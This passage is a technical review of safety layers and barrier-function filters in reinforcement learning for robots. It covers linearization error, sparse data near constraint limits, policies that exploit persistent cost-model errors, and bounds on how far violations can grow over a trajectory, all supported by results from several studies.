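The most effective alternative on SpeedLimit was their own penalty method. It does not correct actions. Instead, it trains the policy with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the estimated long-run cost exceeds a threshold. The results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

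| Task and measure | Safety layer | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit, cost per episode | 76.30 ± 9.07 | 5.44 ± 0.53 |
| SpeedLimit, reward per episode | 651.59 ± 10.70 | 684.86 ± 3.19 |
| MetaDrive, cost per episode | 12.91 ± 1.10 | 4.29 ± 0.71 |
| MetaDrive, success rate | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |

The safety layer was far less safe than the penalty method and earned no more reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to substantial errors in the linear approximation and to the single-step correction, which ignores future risks. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the penalty method avoids both. A third possible cause is the 0/1 cost, which suits a long-run estimate much better than a one-step linear model because a discounted sum of future costs rises gradually as a violation approaches. Running the same layer on the car's actual speed would have shown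 how much of the failure came from the cost signal.

The size of the failure on SpeedLimit is also uncertain. The text puts the safety layer's violations at around 10%, the table lists a cost rate of 0.33, and 76.30 unsafe steps in an episode of 500 would be 15%. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, reports that the safety layer's cost rate on its driving task was 2.59% in test episodes and 3.96% over the whole of training. SafeRL-Kit lists 0.04 for what appears to be the same task, with the same success rate. This matches the figure for the whole of training, so SafeRL-Kit's cost rate probably covers that period too. It would then include the warm-up, the fifth of training in which the layer made no corrections. The warm-up alone could account for up to 0.2 of the 0.33.

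### GUARD: from drones to walking robots

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) tested the layer in a broader comparison, on simulated robots with very different dynamics. It ran eight learning algorithms on tasks in which the robots had to reach goals, push a ball, chase targets or defend an area. All eight used the same underlying learner, TRPO, which ignores costs when used alone. For the safety layers, the first third of training used ordinary TRPO and supplied the data for training the cost model.

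The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training, on the task of reaching goals among eight fixed hazards. The unrolled layer, explained below, corrects actions with a nonlinear cost model.

| Robot | Action components | TRPO alone | Linear layer | Unrolled layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 1.68 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| Arm with three joints | 3 | 23.86 | 0.48 | 8.68 |
| Arm with six joints | 6 | 15.01 | 14.18 | 9.45 |
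| Swimmer | 2 | 11.41 | 4.45 | 10.24 |
| Hopper, one leg | 5 | 7.35 | 8.94 | 8.15 |
| Humanoid, two legs | 6 | 8.23 | 10.15 | 9.30 |
| Walker, two legs | 10 | 9.81 | 12.74 | 9.95 |
| Ant, four legs | 8 | 7.97 | 45.98 | 9.22 |

The linear layer worked very well on the drone and the three-joint arm, and failed badly on the Ant. Zhao and colleagues conclude that linearization suits simple robots with few action components and becomes inaccurate under highly nonlinear dynamics. The number of components alone does not explain the results, because the walker has more of them than the Ant and its cost rose much less. The results correspond more closely to whether a robot has legs, since the cost rose for all four legged robots and fell for all the others. Contact with the ground may therefore cause much of the error, but this is a guess because Zhao and colleagues do not measure the prediction errors.

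Each result is an average over only two random seeds, with no confidence intervals, so the increase for the hopper could easily be chance. The increase for the Ant is less likely to be, because the layer also raised the Ant's cost when the hazards moved toward the robot (from 10.38 to 41.23), when the robot pushed a ball (from 9.47 to 47.76) and when it chased targets (from 6.11 to 16.98). The exception was defending an area, where the linear layer reduced the Ant's cost from 46.19 to 14.79, although the reward fell from 65.98 to −15.00.

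The linear layer's successes also came with lower reward. On the three-joint arm, it cut the cost by 98% but reduced the reward from 19.87 to 4.22, and on the drone the reward fell from 19.65 to 11.00. Part of the safety improvement may therefore have come from the robots doing less.

An ineffective layer would leave the cost roughly unchanged, so it doesn't explain the sixfold increase in the Ant's cost. The corrections may have pointed in the wrong direction, which happens when the learned sensitivity is more than 90 degrees from the true one. They may also have disturbed the Ant's gait and left it stuck inside a hazard, where it would incur a cost at every step. The Ant's reward on this task fell from 59.37 to 24.08, which fits both explanations.

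### The unrolled safety layer

The unrolled safety layer replaces the single projection with a series of small corrections. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in their later study. A neural network Q_c(s, a) estimates the long-run cost, which is the discounted sum of all future costs after taking action a in state s. If the estimate exceeds a threshold δ, the layer takes a step that lowers it:

a ← a − (η/Z) ∇Q_c(s, a).

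Here ∇Q_c is the slope of the estimate with respect to the action, and Z is the largest absolute component of that slope, so no component of the action changes by more than η in one step. The layer recomputes the slope after every step and stops when the estimate is at or below δ, or after 20 steps. With η = 0.05, 20 steps can reduce a component from 1 to 0.

Recomputing the slope lets the correction follow a curve. In the ball example with curvature 1, the layer can apply the same procedure to the exact next signal instead of a long-run cost. Starting from (1, 1), it takes 15 steps and stops at about (0.33, 0.25), where the signal is 0.987. A single projection with a perfect sensitivity left the signal at 1.145.

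The layer therefore removes the error from approximating the cost with one straight line. Because Q_c includes future costs, it also reduces the error of looking only one step ahead. Errors in Q_c remain, so if the network underestimates the cost of an action, the layer stops too early or makes no correction. The steps may also end at an action that is still unsafe, and the update rule does not keep the result close to the proposal. Dalal and colleagues had abandoned a similar procedure partly because the step size was hard to choose. Dividing by Z fixes the size of each step, but components with a small slope still move very little.

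Zhang and colleagues compared the two layers on six tasks that label each step only as safe or unsafe. On a version of SpeedLimit in which a four-legged ant replaces the car, 12.73% of the steps in test episodes were unsafe with the linear layer and 0.63% with the unrolled one. For a quadrotor following a circular path, the rates were 18.79% and 0.17%. The unrolled layer was slower, taking 2.5 milliseconds per decision compared with 0.8, but it could still make 400 decisions per second.

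These figures overstate the benefit of nonlinear correction, because the full method also trains the policy with a penalty on long-run cost, so that its proposals need little correction. Without that penalty, the unrolled corrections left 38.87% of the ant's steps unsafe, three times as many as the linear layer. Zhang and colleagues explain that the proposals of an unconstrained policy can be so far from the safe actions that a series of local steps does not reach them. On the quadrotor task, the corrections alone were enough to bring the rate down to 0.62%. (The table with this figure gives rates about half as high as the main comparison for the same methods, but even twice 0.62% is far below the linear layer's rate.)

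This may also explain why the unrolled layer achieved so little in GUARD. Zhao and colleagues describe only the layer's correction steps and list no penalty among its settings. The layer avoided the large increase in cost that the linear layer caused on the Ant, but it did not make the Ant safer than TRPO alone did.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that replacing the linear approximation with a nonlinear model helps but does not remove prediction error. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested two versions of a neural safety filter on navigation tasks. The version that simulates what would follow a proposed action had no violations. The other relies on a learned value, which is nonlinear but contains errors, and it had some violations, though far fewer than the methods without a filter.

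*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) avoids linearization by training a neural network to map unsafe actions to safe ones, using 100,000 state-action pairs, about half of them unsafe. But it still counts an action as safe if the action causes no immediate violation, so the method would also fail in the coasting spaceship example.

Ju and colleagues built two versions of their shield for the four-legged robot. The first gets its slope by differentiating through a physics simulator, so the slope is accurate only if the simulator matches the robot. The second uses a network trained on recorded transitions to estimate safety directly from the state and action. It needs less computation and depends less on the simulator, but random variations in the training conditions can make its estimates uncertain.

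The method of Dawood and colleagues uses a network to scale each component of the action by a factor between 0 and 1, with the aim of lowering the estimated long-run cost. On an Ant with a speed limit, the five methods they compared it with accumulated between 8 and 42 times as much cost during training, averaged over three seeds. Their method still produced some violations, and in a noise-free run from their robustness test, the accumulated cost reached 412 after a million steps. Shrinking actions suits a speed limit because smaller torques usually mean slower movement. It would help less with a body already coasting toward a wall, since a factor between 0 and 1 cannot turn forward thrust into braking.

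These results do not refute GUARD's finding about the Ant, because Dawood and colleagues limit the robot's speed instead of placing hazards in its way, and they include neither the linear nor the unrolled layer in their comparison. GUARD tested the linear layer without a drift term. A test on the Ant with a drift term and a continuous distance signal would show how much of the failure comes from linearization.

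## Error far from the training data

Collecting more data reduces part of the model's prediction error, but not the part caused by linearization. The reducible part can be large wherever the log contains few similar transitions. Logs often have the fewest transitions near the constraint limit, where the safety layer relies on the model most.

### Random noise, unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

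Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from random variation in the system itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would vanish with unlimited data. If gusts of wind push the ball by a random amount in each step, an engineer can't predict the next gust from any log, but can use a long log to estimate how strong the gusts are and allow for them. If the log contains no fast-moving balls, the model's error at high speed could be almost any size, and the engineer can't estimate it from the log.

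A transition can be unfamiliar because its state is unlike any in the log, in which case the whole sensitivity estimate ĝ(s) may be wrong. It can also be unfamiliar because its action is new in a familiar state. The estimate may then be accurate for the logged actions but wrong for others.

Projection can itself produce actions unlike those in the training data. Suppose an operator always turned two heaters up or down together, so the two components of every logged action are equal. The true sensitivity is (0.6, 0.8), but only the sum of its components, 1.4, can be learned from the log, and the estimate (1, 0.4) fits the data perfectly. With a headroom of 0.5 and a proposal of (1, 1), the model correctly predicts a rise of 1.4. The layer then changes the action to (0.22, 0.69), which is unlike any action in the log. The model predicts that this action will raise the temperature by 0.5, but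 the actual rise is 0.69, which exceeds the headroom.

### Why the network's output gives no warning

A neural network computes ĝ(s) in the same way whether the log contains a thousand similar states or none. Training adjusts the weights to fit the logged transitions, and the training loss does not depend on the output anywhere else. Two networks that fit the log equally well can therefore differ widely outside it. In both cases the output is an ordinary vector, and the layer's check uses it without any sign that it is a guess. (Comparing several networks can provide a warning, though an imperfect one.)

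A bound in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) shows how the error can grow with distance from the data. In simplified form, suppose the error is at most e₀ at every logged point, and the true and learned functions change by at most K and K̂ per unit of distance. At a distance d from the nearest logged point, the error is then at most

e₀ + (K + K̂)d.

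With e₀ = 0.01 and K = K̂ = 0.5, the bound is 0.11 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.51 at a distance of 0.5. An engineer can limit K̂ during training, but K is a property of the unknown system, so the bound is only as reliable as the physical knowledge used to estimate K.

### Why the log is thin near the limit

Operators keep a plant away from its limits, so a log of normal operation has little data near them. Suppose a data center records its temperature every minute for a year, and the 525,600 readings follow a normal distribution with the limit four standard deviations above the mean. About 106 readings then fall within half a standard deviation below the limit, and about 17 lie above it. Because successive readings are similar, these may come from only a few hot afternoons.

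The actions in such readings are often unrepresentative too. Dalal and colleagues note that production systems commonly switch to a conservative backup controller when a warning flag goes up. Log entries near the limit would then contain mostly the backup's actions, such as full cooling, and few of the actions a learning policy might propose.

The paper's own random-action logs had better coverage than this because each episode also started at a random location, which spread the data over the whole region. The ball logs contained no transitions that began outside the box, but they could include some that began in the gap between the layer's limit and the wall. Without such a gap, the layer would have to extrapolate whenever the headroom is negative.

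Random actions also rarely reach some states. In the earlier spaceship example, full thrust for two seconds takes the ship from rest to a speed of 2. If the thrust changes randomly every tenth of a second, the speed has a standard deviation of only 0.26 after two seconds and 0.71 after fifteen. High speeds are therefore rare in the log, but a policy that has learned to head straight for a target reaches them routinely. Similarly, if the reward is highest near the boundary, a policy combined with a safety layer may spend much of its time with no headroom, a condition for which the data center's log has almost no readings.

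*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it a paradox that learning to avoid the dangerous region seems to require data from it. Its algorithm learns a safety index alongside the policy and aims to avoid repeated visits to that region. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a language model to write a cost function stricter than the stated constraint, and adds feedback because the first version may be unreliable. A stricter cost function can classify more logged states as unsafe, but it adds no data on how the system behaves beyond the limit.

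### How choosing an action selects for error

A policy that prefers actions with a low estimated cost tends to pick actions whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Picking an action without looking at the estimates gives an average error of zero, but a policy that picks the lowest estimate always gets the lowest error, because the true costs are equal. The lowest of ten such errors is −1.54σ on average, so the model underestimates the cost of the chosen action by about 1.54σ on average. It overestimates that cost only if all ten errors are positive, which happens once in 1,024 cases.

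The bias grows slowly with the number of actions:

| Number of equally costly actions | Average underestimate of the one that looks cheapest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

The effect on a safety check can be larger than one would expect from these figures. Suppose σ is 0.1, the limit is 1, and each of the ten actions would bring the signal to 1.05. Each action has a 31% chance of passing the check, and the chance that at least one passes is 97.5%, so a policy that searches for an action the layer will accept nearly always finds one.

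The bias is smaller if the true costs differ by much more than σ, because the action with the lowest predicted cost then usually has the lowest true cost. It is also smaller if the errors are similar for all actions. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average underestimate for ten actions is 1.54σ√(1 − ρ), which is half as large at ρ = 0.75 as it is for uncorrelated errors. The linear safety-signal model makes similar errors for similar actions because it uses the same vector ĝ(s) for every action, but opposite actions have opposite errors.

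### How a policy learns to exploit a persistent error

The calculation above involves a single choice and no learning. A policy can also find the constraint model's errors by trial and error, without seeing the model's estimates, if the errors stay the same while the policy trains.

Suppose the ball earns more reward the closer it gets to a wall, and it can approach the wall at ten places. At each place, the layer stops the ball where the predicted signal equals the limit, but the true signal differs from the limit by an error that is fixed for that place. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 across places. A policy that visits all ten places equally often exceeds the limit on about half of its visits, and the average excess over all visits is 0.008. The policy earns the most reward where the layer lets the ball come closest to the wall, so it learns to go there every time. The average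 excess then rises to 0.031, which is again 1.54σ. If the errors changed at random between visits, the policy could not learn to favor one place, whereas choosing the lowest estimate would still select for error each time. A learning policy may also leave the region covered by the data and find errors much larger than those the engineer measured.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows with a counterexample that observing violations may not stop them. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the permitted cost is 0. Because the training data did not include the unsafe event, the model predicts zero cost for both actions. The algorithm raises the weight of the cost penalty whenever the real cost exceeds the permitted cost, so the weight grows without limit. But the penalty is the weight times the predicted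 cost, which is zero, so the policy continues to choose the unsafe action unless the cost model changes.

### Experiments on selection and exploitation

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested planning with a learned model on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. In each of 30 rounds, the program collected 500 transitions, refitted the model, and computed the policy with the highest reward among those whose cumulative cost in the model stayed within a limit. The version that made no allowance for model error eventually approached the best possible reward and cost, but it broke the limit more often during training than any other version.

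Another version added a penalty to the predicted cost. The penalty was larger for actions the program had rarely tried in a given state, and its overall scale rose or fell with the real cost of the latest policy. This version had no violations on any grid. With a fixed scale, the average cost over all grids was below the limit from the second round on, but violations kept accumulating on individual grids.

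The program computes each policy from scratch with a newly fitted model, so selection explains the violations more naturally than gradual exploitation does. However, the experiment does not distinguish between the two, and it limits a policy's cumulative cost instead of projecting single actions.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, tested a filter closer to a safety layer. It plans several steps ahead and, of the actions that could start a safe plan, picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. The plan must also stay where the model is certain, meaning that random noise accounts for at least 70% or 90% of the total predicted variance, depending on the task. They compared it with an earlier neural network filter that has no such rule, on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone, with eight random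 seeds each.

The new filter had fewer violations during training than the older one at a similar reward, and the improvement was greater on the cart-pole and the drone. The paper suggests that the older filter lacks protection against model exploitation, which becomes a bigger problem with more dimensions. This is plausible, but the filters also differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't test the new filter with only the certainty rule removed.

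The rule also restricts the policy. In the drone evaluation, the new filter changed 81% to 100% of actions, compared with at most 39% for the older filter, although many of the changes may have been small. The new filter also took at least 10 seconds to compute each action, which is far too slow for a real flight.

### Retraining the model during deployment

Retraining can remove a persistent error if the policy's own transitions are added to the data. In the heater example, once the log contains the transition for the corrected action, only the true sensitivity fits all the data. A single violation is enough because the new action differs from all the earlier ones and the example has no noise.

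Dalal and colleagues report that continued training brought no benefit, but they give this only one sentence and no figures. The result is unsurprising for the ball, because the same velocity moves it by nearly the same amount everywhere in the box, so new states add little to a log that already covers the box. SafeRL-Kit, which kept training its cost model, used tasks where the dynamics vary much more from state to state.

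Retraining has several drawbacks:

- The layer usually has to approve an unsafe action before the data can reveal that the action is unsafe. Ma and colleagues refitted their model after every episode and also penalized uncertainty. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, only 1.7 of 100 training episodes broke the limit on average. In a car-racing task that allowed no skidding, about 93 of 200 did.
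- Overestimates of the cost are harder to correct. If the model wrongly predicts that a region is dangerous, the layer keeps the system out and no data from the region arrives.
- New data can be less varied than the original log. If the program discards old transitions, and the layer always makes the same correction in a given state, the remaining data cannot show how each component of the action affects the signal.
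- Any test of the layer applies only to the model that the engineer tested, so each update requires another test.

A fixed model is reasonable when the log covers the states and actions that the policy will use, the system does not change, and a violation would be very damaging. Retraining makes more sense when the policy reaches new states or the equipment wears, if early violations are tolerable or a backup controller can prevent serious harm. An engineer can also keep the model fixed during operation, retrain it offline on the old and new data, and replace the old model only after testing the new one on recent transitions near the limit.

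Retraining does not help with a hazard that the safety signal omits. A layer that limits only temperature learns nothing about a leaking pipe, however much data it gets. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classifies such an omission as a specification error, separate from errors in predicting the cost.

### Regression for shifted data

Liu and colleagues designed a regression method that assumes covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs differs between the training data and the new data while the physics stays the same. The method trains the model to predict well against an adversary that chooses the worst dynamics still consistent with the training data.

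The resulting prediction depends on the ratio r of two densities: how common a state is in the log, divided by how common it is on the planned trajectory. With the usual quadratic features, the predicted variance is

σ² = 1 / (2rθ + 1/σ₀²),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation assumed before seeing any data, and θ is a learned parameter. With σ₀ = 1 and θ = 50, the predicted standard deviation is 0.10 at r = 1, 0.30 at r = 0.1 and 0.71 at r = 0.01. Where the log has no data, the prediction returns to the initial assumption, so the method does give the warning that an ordinary network lacks.

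They also prove a bound on the average squared error along the new trajectory, proportional to the largest ratio of the new density to the old one. If states occur up to ten times as often in the trajectory as in the log, the bound is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. If the trajectory enters a region absent from the log, the bound is infinite.

Their exploration procedure therefore moves away from the data gradually. For each trajectory in a pool of candidates, it uses the predicted uncertainty to calculate how far the system might stray. It discards every trajectory that might become unsafe, follows the most ambitious of the rest, and refits the model to the new data. In simulation, this let a pendulum swing wider in wind and a drone land faster without hitting the ground too hard. The drone also landed faster than when the same procedure used Gaussian processes, a standard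 method for estimating uncertainty.

Because the proven bounds are hard to evaluate, the procedure replaces them with the largest predicted standard deviation on the trajectory, multiplied by a constant (0.5 for the pendulum and 1 for the drone). A normally distributed error stays within 0.5 standard deviations only 38% of the time and within one standard deviation 68% of the time. Using the largest value on the trajectory adds some caution, but the successful simulations are not evidence that the formal guarantee held.

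This method would need two changes to work in a safety layer. The learned part of the model depends only on position and velocity, so it cannot detect an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) applies the same kind of regression with both the state and the control as inputs. The ratio r also requires a planned trajectory, but a one-step layer has no information about which states the policy will visit next.

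### Filters that stay near the data

Another approach is to keep the system in states that resemble the training data. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a barrier function that is positive in states like those in the data and negative elsewhere. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the barrier rule.

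The method needs only safe demonstrations. To get examples of unfamiliar states, it trains another network to imitate the demonstrator, picks actions to which this network assigns low probability, and uses a learned dynamics model to predict the state each would lead to one step later. The barrier function is trained to be negative in those states. Another term in the training loss requires the demonstrated actions to satisfy the barrier rule, which keeps the filter from becoming needlessly strict.

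They tested the filter on two simulated tasks with camera images as input. In one, a robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four turns, so the filter had to steer. They compared the filter with a simpler one that accepts an action only if its likelihood under the imitation network is high enough. The table gives the simpler filter's results at its strictest setting. Correction size is the sum of the squared changes to the action.

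| Task and measure | No filter | Barrier filter | Likely-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, time in collision or outside the room | 46.72% | 0.28% | 2.48% |
| Navigation, size of corrections | 0 | 109.2 | 189.1 |
| Driving, time in collision | 81.00% | 1.56% | 8.78% |
| Driving, size of corrections | 0 | 278.1 | 750.8 |

The barrier filter was safer than the simpler filter and changed the actions less. One likely reason is that a common action can still lead toward a state from which the system cannot return to familiar states, and the barrier rule is meant to prevent this. The comparison is also weakened because the simpler filter tries 200 random actions and, if none is likely enough, applies the original proposal uncorrected. However, the simpler filter had access to the true state, while the barrier filter received only images.

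Castañeda and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points. Their filter also relies on a learned dynamics model, so prediction errors can make it approve an action that takes the system outside the region covered by the training data.

Staying near the data is safe only if the demonstrations exclude crashes and any state from which a crash is already unavoidable. The random logs of Dalal and colleagues would not meet this condition, because some episodes ended at a wall. A filter trained on them could classify the last moments before a collision as close to the data. An engineer would have to remove those episodes, or at least their final steps.

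The filter can also rule out better behavior than the demonstrator's. If operators always kept a data center five degrees below its limit, a filter trained on their log would also act to keep it there, even if running three degrees warmer would be safe and save energy. The predictive filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues relaxes this restriction by retraining its model as new data arrives, so the region where the model is certain can grow.

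## How one-step errors weaken safety over a trajectory

Staying near the training data can keep each prediction error small, but small errors could add up over the thousands of steps a robot may take. Whether they do depends on how the safety layer responds. The layer measures the safety signal again before each action, so an error in one step shows up as a smaller safety margin in the next, and the layer can act to restore the margin. Under the right conditions, this bounds how far the system can go past its safety limit, however long it runs.

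### Input-to-state safety

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) makes this idea precise. Let h be a control barrier function with the intended safe set h ≥ 0, and let d be a disturbance that alters the system's motion. The system is input-to-state safe if, for all disturbances up to some size, a system that starts in the larger set

h(x) ≥ −ρ(‖d‖∞)

never leaves it. Here ‖d‖∞ is the greatest size that the disturbance reaches at any time, and ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0. Without a disturbance, the larger set is the same as the intended one. A model error counts as a disturbance because it makes the system move differently from the prediction.

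The "input" in input-to-state safety is the disturbance, not the control action. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses the term "disturbance-to-state safety" to avoid confusion.

Input-to-state safety keeps the state within a set larger than the safe set, so it limits the size of a violation but does not prevent one. To prevent violations of a physical limit, an engineer has to define h with enough margin that the larger set still lies within that limit.

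### The long-run bound

For systems that move in time steps, the barrier rule requires h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s), where 0 < η ≤ 1. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that, with a perfect model, h can fall no faster than the geometric sequence (1 − η)ᵗh₀. Therefore, h never becomes negative.

Now suppose that the layer enforces the rule on the predicted value of h, and that the true value is never more than ε below the prediction. Then h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε, and applying this t times gives

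hₜ ≥ (1 − η)ᵗh₀ − (ε/η)[1 − (1 − η)ᵗ].

As t grows, the right-hand side approaches −ε/η. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1, the long-run bound is h ≥ −0.2, which allows a violation ten times the one-step error. If h is the headroom below a limit of 1, the signal could reach 1.2. It cannot go higher because at h = −0.2 the layer must choose an action with a predicted h of at least −0.18, and the true h can be at most 0.02 lower than predicted.

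In the worst case, starting from h₀ = 0.5, h first becomes negative at step 12 and falls below −0.19 only at step 41. A ten-step test would therefore find no violation.

The bound depends on η as much as on ε:

| η | Lowest long-run value of h with ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.01 | −2 |

The first row corresponds to the rule of Dalal and colleagues, under which a violation is never larger than a single prediction error. With η = 0, the layer would only stop h from falling further and would not restore lost headroom, so the errors could add up without limit. But a large η can require a correction that may be too large for the motors to make in one step. If the signal is 0.2 over its limit, η = 1 requires the layer to remove the whole excess in one step, while η = 0.1 requires it to remove only 0.02. All of these bounds assume that the layer can always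 find an action that satisfies its own constraint.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain ε from the error of a dynamics model. Its controllers use a compressed description of the state. If the predicted next state is never more than D from the true one in this description, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, then ε = LD. With D = 0.01 and L = 2, this gives the 0.02 in the example. The bound D has to hold at every state in a chosen region, not only on average.

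### The bound in continuous time

In continuous time, suppose that the filter enforces ḣ ≥ −kh on the predicted rate of change, where k is a positive constant, and that the true rate is never more than δ̄ below the prediction. Then ḣ ≥ −kh − δ̄. At h = −δ̄/k the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further, and the bound is

h ≥ −δ̄/k.

With k = 1 per second and δ̄ = 0.2 per second, this is again −0.2. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, these values correspond approximately to η = 0.1 and ε = 0.02.

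A controller can shrink the larger set by pushing harder away from the boundary. Suppose a disturbance of size at most d̄ is added to the action, and v is the sensitivity of ḣ to the action. An extra push of v/σ, where σ is a tuning constant, raises ḣ by v²/σ, while the disturbance lowers it by at most vd̄. Their net effect on ḣ is at least −σd̄²/4, so h ≥ −σd̄²/(4k). *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives a bound of this form for an inverted pendulum and lets σ vary with h. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a similar construction for humanoid robots.

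An extra push works best against disturbances such as wind, whose size does not depend on the action. But the effect of an error in the learned sensitivity grows with the action, so the extra push also increases that effect.

### Projection-to-state safety

The size of a disturbance can greatly overstate its danger. Suppose the model omits a steady wind that pushes a ball along a wall at 0.3 per second. With k = 1, a bound based on the size of this error allows h to fall to −0.3, even though the wind does not move the ball closer to the wall.

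Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, therefore count only the error's effect on the rate of change of h. The "projection" in the name reduces the whole state to the single number h and has nothing to do with projecting an action. The projected disturbance is

δ(x) = b̃(x) + g̃(x)ᵀa*(x),

where b̃ is the error in the predicted baseline change of h, g̃ is the error in the learned sensitivity of ḣ, and a*(x) is the action that the filter executes. (The paper writes the second term as ã(x)ᵀk(x).) This is the continuous-time counterpart of the prediction error at the executed action, and negative values are the dangerous ones. If |δ| never exceeds δ̄, then h ≥ −δ̄/k. In the wind example, δ is zero and the ball stays within the intended safe set.

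Learning the baseline change and the sensitivity more accurately reduces δ̄, which shrinks the larger set toward the intended one. Errors in parts of the dynamics that do not affect h do not enlarge the set.

### The Segway experiments

Taylor and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that a moderate model error can make a barrier filter fail on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. The filter had to limit how far and how fast the vehicle tipped. In simulation, they changed the vehicle's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the filter's model, and h fell below zero twice. A filter with corrections learned from ten runs with different starting conditions kept h above zero. On a real Segway with a limit on its tipping speed, the original filter also let h fall below zero, and corrections learned from three runs prevented this.

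The 2020 paper tested the bound in simulation and on a real Segway. In simulation, the Segway had to stay within one meter of its starting point despite sensor noise and a delay in the controls. On the real vehicle, the filter had to keep the tilt and tipping speed within an ellipse around the balanced position, while the requested motion would have quickly tipped the vehicle over. In both tests, Taylor and colleagues trained the corrections over several runs, made one more run with the learned controller, and calculated δ along its path with and without the learned corrections in the model.

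The corrections reduced the worst error in both tests, which raised the lower bound on h. The measured h stayed above both bounds. Taylor and colleagues note that the bounds are conservative because they apply the worst error of the run to every moment.

However, they calculated the worst error, δ̄, after the run, from the same path the bound describes. If the filter met its own constraint throughout, h ≥ −δ̄/k must hold for that path, apart from measurement and timing errors. The tests show that learning reduced the error, but the bound gave no guarantee before the run. A stronger test would fix δ̄ from one set of runs and check it on new ones. The tests also do not compare two controllers, since both values of δ̄ come from the learned controller's path.

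### Learned state-action barrier functions

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds an allowance for learning error into the filter. Its state-action barrier function Q(x, a) scores an action directly, so the filter does not need to predict the next state. A second function, q(x), scores states. When the functions are exact, a score of zero or less means safe, which is the opposite of the sign convention for h.

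One way to learn the two functions uses an expert controller that is known to be safe from some set of starting states. Training aims to satisfy two conditions:

- Q(x, expert's action) ≤ βq(x), so the filter always has at least one acceptable action in a safe state.
- q(x′) ≤ Q(x, a), so the score of an action is an upper limit on the score of the next state x′.

The constant β, which is at least 0 and less than 1, plays the role of 1 − η.

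Suppose the learned functions violate each condition by at most ε. The method then tightens the state constraint by 2ε/(1 − β) when learning the functions and relaxes the filter's constraint from Q ≤ 0 to Q ≤ (1 + β)ε/(1 − β). Without the relaxation, a learning error could make every action look unsafe and leave the filter with nothing to choose. The tighter state constraint compensates for the relaxed filter.

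In a simulation of a vehicle among obstacles, He and colleagues used β = 0.1 and found ε = 0.083. The formulas then give a tightening of 0.184, which they rounded up to 0.2, and an action threshold of 0.101. One can check that these values fit together:

- In the worst permitted state, q = 0.184.
- The expert's action there has a score of at most 0.1 × 0.184 + 0.083 = 0.101, so the filter can accept it.
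- Any accepted action leads to a state with q of at most 0.101 + 0.083 = 0.184.

The vehicle therefore never leaves the set of permitted states. Tightening the constraints works much less well when β is close to 1. With the same ε and β = 0.9, the tightening would be 1.66. The vehicle's speed must lie between 0 and 1, so tightening both ends by more than 0.5 would rule out every speed.

The guarantee holds only if the expert controller is used, the trajectory starts in the learned safe set, and ε holds for every state in that set and every available action. The last condition is the hardest to establish. He and colleagues checked it at the training samples and used Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical bound for averages, to argue that it holds elsewhere with high confidence. The inequality requires independent samples and a function chosen without using them, but the networks had been trained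 on these same samples. Even with fresh samples, it could not rule out rare exceptions.

Their statistical comparison used another version of Q, learned by reinforcement learning without an expert. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because its learning error may have no bound. They ran several controllers from 141 random starting states:

| Controller | Safe trajectories, no filter | Filter with learned dynamics | Filter with Q |
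|---|---|---|---|
| Steering toward the target only | 58.16% | 79.43% | 100% |
| Learned policy without safety training | 70.92% | 79.43% | 96.45% |

The filter in the middle column combined a learned dynamics model with a learned barrier function. The dynamics model's mean squared error was only 0.000238, yet 29 of the 141 trajectories were unsafe with either controller. He et al. think the errors of the model and the barrier function probably compounded each other. The barrier function was also trained to look only 20 steps ahead, which may have contributed.

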